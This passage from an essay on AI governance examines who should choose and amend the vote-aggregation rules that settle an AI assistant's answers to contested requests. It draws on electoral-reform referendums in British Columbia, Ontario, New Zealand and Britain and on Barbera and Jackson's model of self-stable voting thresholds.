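This is good evidence that people behave differently under a rule they have chosen. But the rule set the payoffs of a game, not how votes were counted, and the researchers imposed majority voting on everyone. They also measured cooperation, not losers' willingness to accept a result. Engelmann and Grüner's participants did suggest voting rules, but the computer applied one person's suggestion, so the group had not voted for its rule.

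Opinion polls usually cover broader questions. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 55 percent of US adults wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives. That control could come from better settings, stricter laws or a public vote, so the figure doesn't show whom people would trust to choose an aggregation rule.

None of these studies tests whether people whose preferred response loses accept the result more readily if they voted on the method. A direct test would let some groups choose between Borda and ranked pairs, impose the same rule on other groups, and compare how readily the losers in each accept the result.

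It would also have to distinguish two kinds of loser. If the 23 people choose between rules based only on the response each rule produces, ranked pairs beats Borda and the assistant writes the plain essay. Fourteen people had a different first choice. Ten of them also voted against ranked pairs, so they have lost twice, and the second loss gives them no new reason to accept the first. The other four wanted the assistant to decline but preferred ranked pairs to Borda, so they are the only losers who can be told that they voted for the method.

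## Dividing the choice, and changing the rule later

Somebody has to list the possible rules, pick one, approve or reject that pick, and decide later whether to change the rule. A different group can do each of these tasks.

Suppose a developer needs a rule for contested requests like the abortion essay. Voting theorists could list the possible rules, and their disagreements about values would matter less if they didn't make the final choice. An assembly of randomly selected people could choose a rule after learning about near-copies and cycles. A wider vote or a regulator could then approve the choice, in case the assembly's members were unusual. The developer would say which rules it can't build and carry out the one that was approved.

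| Task | Who might do it | Weakness this limits | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing up the menu | Experts | Most people can't see a rule's faults | Experts can leave out a sound rule they dislike |
| Picking a rule | A random assembly | Experts and developers have values and interests of their own | Members may differ from the people they represent |
| Approving the pick | A wider vote or a regulator | An assembly may be unrepresentative | Most voters will know little about the rules, and companies can lobby a regulator |
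| Changing the rule | A later assembly, under a stricter procedure | People in power could rewrite the rule to suit themselves | A bad rule may be hard to remove |

The list of rules on offer needs the closest scrutiny because, with the 23 ballots, an organizer could get any of the three responses by choosing which two rules to include. One safeguard is to make the experts publish a reason for each rule they exclude and to let the assembly restore an excluded rule.

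### Public votes on voting rules

Several governments have divided the choice of an electoral system in this way.

| Vote | Who set the menu | Approval threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | A citizens' assembly, within terms set by the province | 60% of votes, and a majority in 48 of 79 districts | 57.7% for change, with a majority in 77 districts |
| Ontario, 2007 | A citizens' assembly | 60% of votes, and a majority in 64 districts | 36.9% for change |
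| New Zealand, 1992 | The government, using options a royal commission had discussed | Simple majority, not binding | 84.7% for change |
| New Zealand, 1993 | Voters, through the 1992 vote | Simple majority | 53.9% for change |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | Parliament | Simple majority | 32% for change |

In every case, elected politicians set the threshold.

British Columbia gave ordinary citizens the largest role. *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the final report of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, describes how it selected them. Organizers wrote to 23,034 people drawn at random from the voters list; 1,715 were interested, and 964 of those came to selection meetings. There, staff drew names from a hat until they had one man and one woman from each of the 79 districts. The draw produced nobody from the province's First Nations, so the organizers drew two Aboriginal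 members separately. The draw was random, but only about 7 percent of the people invited had volunteered for it.

Members spent six weekends studying electoral systems with two political scientists, and graduate students led small discussion groups. They then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In the fall they worked out two systems in detail. Under mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), people vote for a party and a local candidate, and the party vote determines each party's share of seats. Under the single transferable vote (STV), people rank candidates in districts with several seats, and votes that a candidate doesn't need go to the voters' next choices. Members preferred STV by 123 to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping first-past-the-post and 146 to 7 to recommend STV.

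Voters could only accept or reject that recommendation. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) reports that 57.69 percent voted in favor. The reform easily met the requirement for majorities across the districts but fell short of the required 60 percent of the vote, so the province kept its old system.

New Zealand changed its voting system with less support than STV received in British Columbia. If the two had swapped thresholds, New Zealand would have kept first-past-the-post and British Columbia would have adopted STV. The politicians who set the thresholds therefore affected the outcome as much as the people who studied the systems or voted on them.

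British Columbia's politicians had a reason to resist a new voting system, since they had all won their seats under the old one. In the 2001 election, the opposition won 42 percent of the vote but only two of 79 seats. But the government elected that year also created the assembly, and the legislature unanimously approved the referendum's conditions. The 60 percent threshold may also reflect an honest belief that basic rules should have broad support.

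Later votes provide some evidence for each side of that argument. When British Columbia voted on STV again in 2009, only 39.1 percent supported it, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia. That could mean the 2005 majority was a passing one that the threshold rightly stopped. In New Zealand, however, 57.8 percent voted in 2011 to keep MMP, a larger share than had voted to adopt it, according to Roberts's *Results of the 1992 and 2011 indicative referendums*. Unlike British Columbians, who had never tried STV, New Zealanders had used their new system before voting on it again.

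### How New Zealand avoided a single take-it-or-leave-it offer

On New Zealand's first ballot, voters chose whether to change the voting system and which of four alternatives they preferred if it changed. Those who wanted to keep first-past-the-post could still help choose its rival. According to the New Zealand Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums*, MMP won 70.5 percent on the second question, against 17.4 percent for STV and less than 7 percent for each of the others. The counting method mattered little, because MMP was the first choice of a majority and would also have won under instant runoff or ranked pairs.

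The government had promised a second, binding vote between the winning system, MMP, and first-past-the-post. Support for change was much lower in that vote than in the first, but turnout rose from 55.2 percent in 1992, when the referendum was held alone, to 85.2 percent in 1993, when it coincided with a general election. Support may also have been lower because some people wanted a change but not MMP.

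An independent panel led by the Chief Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, explained the options before both votes. *The 1992 referendum*, a history of the first vote, notes that the panel struggled to explain the alternatives because nobody had officially specified how each would work. By 1993 Parliament had passed a detailed law for MMP, so the panel could tell voters exactly what they were voting on.

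The British vote had no such first stage. Parliament offered only instant runoff, which the British call the alternative vote. People who wanted a proportional system could not vote for one.

Parliament also argued over whether people who didn't vote should affect the result. The House of Lords voted to make the referendum binding only if 40 percent of the electorate took part, which supporters thought would give the result greater legitimacy, according to BBC News' *Lords vote for 40% turnout threshold for AV referendum*. Hansard's *Wednesday 16th February 2011* (2011) shows that the Commons rejected the idea on the grounds that people who stay home shouldn't determine the outcome. The Lords gave way. Turnout was 42.2 percent, so the requirement would have made no difference.

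A turnout requirement can reward opponents of a proposal for not voting, which could matter a great deal in a vote on an AI system, where turnout may be low. Suppose a new rule needs 40 percent turnout to pass, and 42 of every 100 people vote, with 22 for it and 20 against. If three of the opponents stay home, turnout falls to 39 percent and the proposal fails, although it had more support than opposition either way.

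### What carries over to AI

The assemblies give good reason to think ordinary people can choose between complicated rules if they have time and teaching, but less reason to think everyone else will follow their advice. Ontario's assembly backed mixed-member proportional voting by 94 to 8, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *38th Parliament, 2nd Session* (2007), but 63 percent of voters rejected it six months later. *The 2007 Provincial Election and Electoral System Referendum in Ontario* reports turnout of 53 percent, then the lowest in the province's history.

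Two explanations are plausible. Assembly members may have learned things that most voters never heard, or people who volunteer for months of meetings may already be keener on reform. An AI developer could test this by giving a second random sample of people a shorter course and asking them to approve or reject the assembly's chosen rule. If this group also supported the rule, self-selection would be a less likely explanation for the assembly's enthusiasm.

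Public votes sometimes go against the status quo. *Le référendum britannique sur le système de vote alternatif*, a comparative study of Britain's referendum on the alternative vote, finds that electoral reform has succeeded at referendums more often than people commonly believe.

Much of the legal and administrative structure behind these votes has no equivalent in AI. Elections BC had a list of voters and a legal duty to run the vote impartially, while a chatbot's developer has only a list of account holders. New Zealand's new electoral law took effect automatically once a majority voted for it. A company can promise to adopt the winning rule, but somebody outside the company needs the power to enforce that promise.

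Voters also knew what they would keep if they rejected a reform. A developer that has never noticed it already uses a rule can't tell people what a "no" vote would keep, so it should write down that rule before asking anyone to replace it.

### Rules that survive their own procedure for change

After a group adopts a threshold, its members may come to prefer a different one. Barbera and Jackson work out when the members would vote to change it.

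In their model, a group votes on changes to the status quo, and a change passes if at least s people support it. Each person favors any given change with their own probability, independently of the others. As in Rae's calculation, people choose s before they know which changes will come up, and each wants to lose as rarely as possible. Like the dissenter, people who seldom favor change tend to want a high threshold, while those who often favor it tend to want a low one.

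A threshold s is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than s people would prefer that threshold to s. This is easier to satisfy than Koray's test, which requires a rule to select itself, because a self-stable threshold only has to avoid being voted out.

If everyone has the same probability of favoring change, simple majority is self-stable, and in a group with an odd number of members no other threshold is. This is true even if everyone opposes 99 percent of changes, because when people are equally cautious, each is more likely to be on the larger side of any split than on the smaller one, so they all want the larger side to win.

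When people differ, there may be no self-stable threshold. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five people. Three each favor half of all changes, the fourth favors 37.5 percent, and the fifth favors 18.75 percent. The table shows how often each would lose.

| Votes needed for a change | Each of the first three | Fourth person | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.7% | 56.2% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 39.5% | 53.5% |
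| 3 | 32.2% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 43.0% | 31.6% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 36.6% | 17.9% |

Suppose a change needs two votes. The fourth and fifth people would rather it needed three, and their two votes are enough to make that change. The first three people would then rather go back to two, and they have the three votes they now need. The group can go back and forth forever. It would also vote to replace the other thresholds, because everyone would rather require two votes than one and four than five, and four people would rather require three votes than four.

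The first three gain only 0.2 percentage points by going back to two, so real people might not bother to vote for the change. The model assumes they will vote for any improvement, however small.

A separate threshold for amendments ends the cycle. Suppose ordinary changes need three votes, but changing that threshold needs four. If three people want to lower it and one wants to raise it, neither side has the four votes needed, so it stays at three.

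Barbera and Jackson prove that no group will vote to change its threshold if it makes ordinary decisions by simple majority and requires unanimity to change the threshold. Simple majority produces the fewest defeats overall, so any change that helps some people must hurt someone else, who can block it.

Lower amendment thresholds don't always work. In another of their examples, 11 of 16 people each favor 99 percent of changes and the other five each favor 1 percent. Simple majority requires nine votes. When exactly six people support a change, they are almost certainly all from the 11, so each of the 11 is more likely than not to be among them. All 11 therefore want changes to need only six votes, and their votes are just enough for the two-thirds majority needed to amend the rule. A simple majority rule that takes two-thirds to amend survives only if about a third of the group opposes lowering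 the threshold for changes and about a third opposes raising it.

A rule that takes less support to change than to use is worse still. California used to require two-thirds support in local votes on school bonds, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. In 2000 they lowered it to 55 percent with 53.4 percent in favor, too little support to pass a school bond even under the new rule.

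### How a poor rule becomes permanent

Self-stability doesn't show that a rule is good, and Barbera and Jackson don't claim that it does. If the group of five starts with a rule that takes four votes to make ordinary changes and all five to amend the rule itself, four members will want to lower the threshold for ordinary changes to three. That would cut the average rate of defeat from 35.6 to 30.7 percent. But the fifth member would lose 28.3 percent of the time instead of 17.6 percent, so she vetoes the amendment.

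If changing a threshold requires unanimity, it stays in place unless the group can find another that helps someone and hurts nobody. A strict amendment procedure therefore gives great power to the people who pick the first rule. A developer could adopt a rule it likes, announce that only a large supermajority can change it, and describe this as protection for users.

Voters can also lock in a rule before they know much about it. The Australian Capital Territory chose a proportional system called Hare–Clark by referendum in 1992. In February 1995, on the same day voters first used the system, 65 percent of them agreed to entrench it, making it harder to change.

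Requiring unanimity is the only arrangement that is stable for every group, but with millions of chatbot users voting, it would mean never changing anything. Any workable amendment threshold therefore carries some risk of instability.

The model also covers only yes-or-no votes, such as whether to adopt a proposed amendment to an AI model's written principles, so it doesn't address the choice between Borda and ranked pairs. It assumes that losing is equally bad whether a person wanted the change or opposed it, and that the group's membership stays fixed. A chatbot's users may change a good deal between versions, so a threshold that suited the first users may not suit later ones.

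### Amending the rule of a system that keeps changing

Developers retrain AI systems far more often than countries change their electoral laws. This makes it easier to correct a bad rule, but also to change a good one without anyone noticing. An amendment procedure can work only if the organizers first define what counts as an amendment. Otherwise, a developer could keep the scoring formula, change the cutoff or the number of opinion groups, and claim that the rule is the same. The procedure should treat those details as part of the rule.

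A fixed review date is the mildest safeguard. The New Zealand law that introduced MMP required a parliamentary committee to start reviewing the system in April 2000, after the second scheduled MMP election. *The 1993 referendum*, a history of the second vote, says the promise of a review reassured many people that they could undo the change. British Columbia's assembly wanted a review after three elections, with citizens involved.

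In both plans, people would have used the rule before they judged it. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a review after the public has used two or three models trained under the rule. But the developer could put off the review by delaying a release, so the schedule also needs a calendar deadline. Developers could also hold a review that changes nothing. Many New Zealanders thought the law guaranteed them another referendum, but it only required the committee to consider one. An AI developer should say in advance whether its review can end in a binding vote.

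An expiry clause is stronger, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. The 60 percent threshold in Ontario's *Electoral System Referendum Act, 2007* expired when the legislature next dissolved, so no later referendum would inherit it automatically. A legislature can therefore set a threshold to expire, though this example doesn't show that doing so leads to better rules.

What happens after a rule expires matters more than the expiry date. If the developer may use any rule it likes until people agree on a new one, it gains by making agreement difficult. If the old rule continues, its supporters gain in the same way, and the expiry clause achieves nothing. If people can't agree, the next rule could instead be drawn at random from the menu the experts approved. Nobody could then be sure of getting the rule they wanted by blocking agreement. In Hoffmann and Renes's experiment, people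 were willing to accept majority voting over a coin flip, which gives this idea some support, but users might reasonably dislike having a chatbot's rule chosen by lot.

Barbera and Jackson's model supports requiring a supermajority to change the rule, but British Columbia shows that this can let a minority block a change most voters want. Anyone who benefits from the current rule can abuse the supermajority requirement, whether that is the developer, the experts who drew up the menu or a contented minority of users. New Zealand's two votes suggest a gentler alternative of requiring two simple majorities a year apart. This would stop a brief surge of anger from rewriting the rule, without letting 41 percent overrule 59 percent indefinitely. The developer could still exploit the delay, for example by releasing a more agreeable model just before the second vote.

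The developer will probably also want a veto, and will sometimes need one, because the public can ask for things that a list of principles can't deliver, such as an AI that reports illegal activity. British Columbia handled a similar problem by telling its assembly at the start that it could recommend any voting system that fit the Canadian constitution and the parliamentary system. A developer could likewise list its grounds for a veto in advance, such as illegality or technical impossibility, and give a written reason whenever it used the veto.

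A developer can steer the result even with a limited veto. Suppose an assembly picks ranked pairs, and the developer rejects it as too slow to compute. If the 23 people then each vote for whichever of the two remaining rules gives the result they prefer, Borda beats instant runoff by 15 to 8, and the assistant adds the other side's arguments to the essay. A developer that wanted this response could get it without proposing a rule. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to test the stated reason and overturn the veto.

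Trial runs would give people evidence about an amendment before they vote on it. The developer would apply the current rule and the alternatives to the same ballots and compare the results. This takes little compute when the rule only selects principles for a written list, because the developer can compare the lists without training a model. Seeing how those lists affect behavior takes much more compute, because it requires training a model on each. Berker and colleagues' tests on city elections show that such comparisons are practical for ballots. Nobody appears to have compared aggregation rules by training a model for each rule on the same set of public votes.

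A developer could bias a trial by choosing ballots that make its preferred rule look good, so an outsider should choose them, preferably from several past consultations. The organizers should also hide the names of the responses until after the vote, so that people don't simply back the rule that gives them the answer they want. Voters would still see how often adding a near-copy of a response changed each rule's winner, and how often each rule picked a response that a third of people ranked last.
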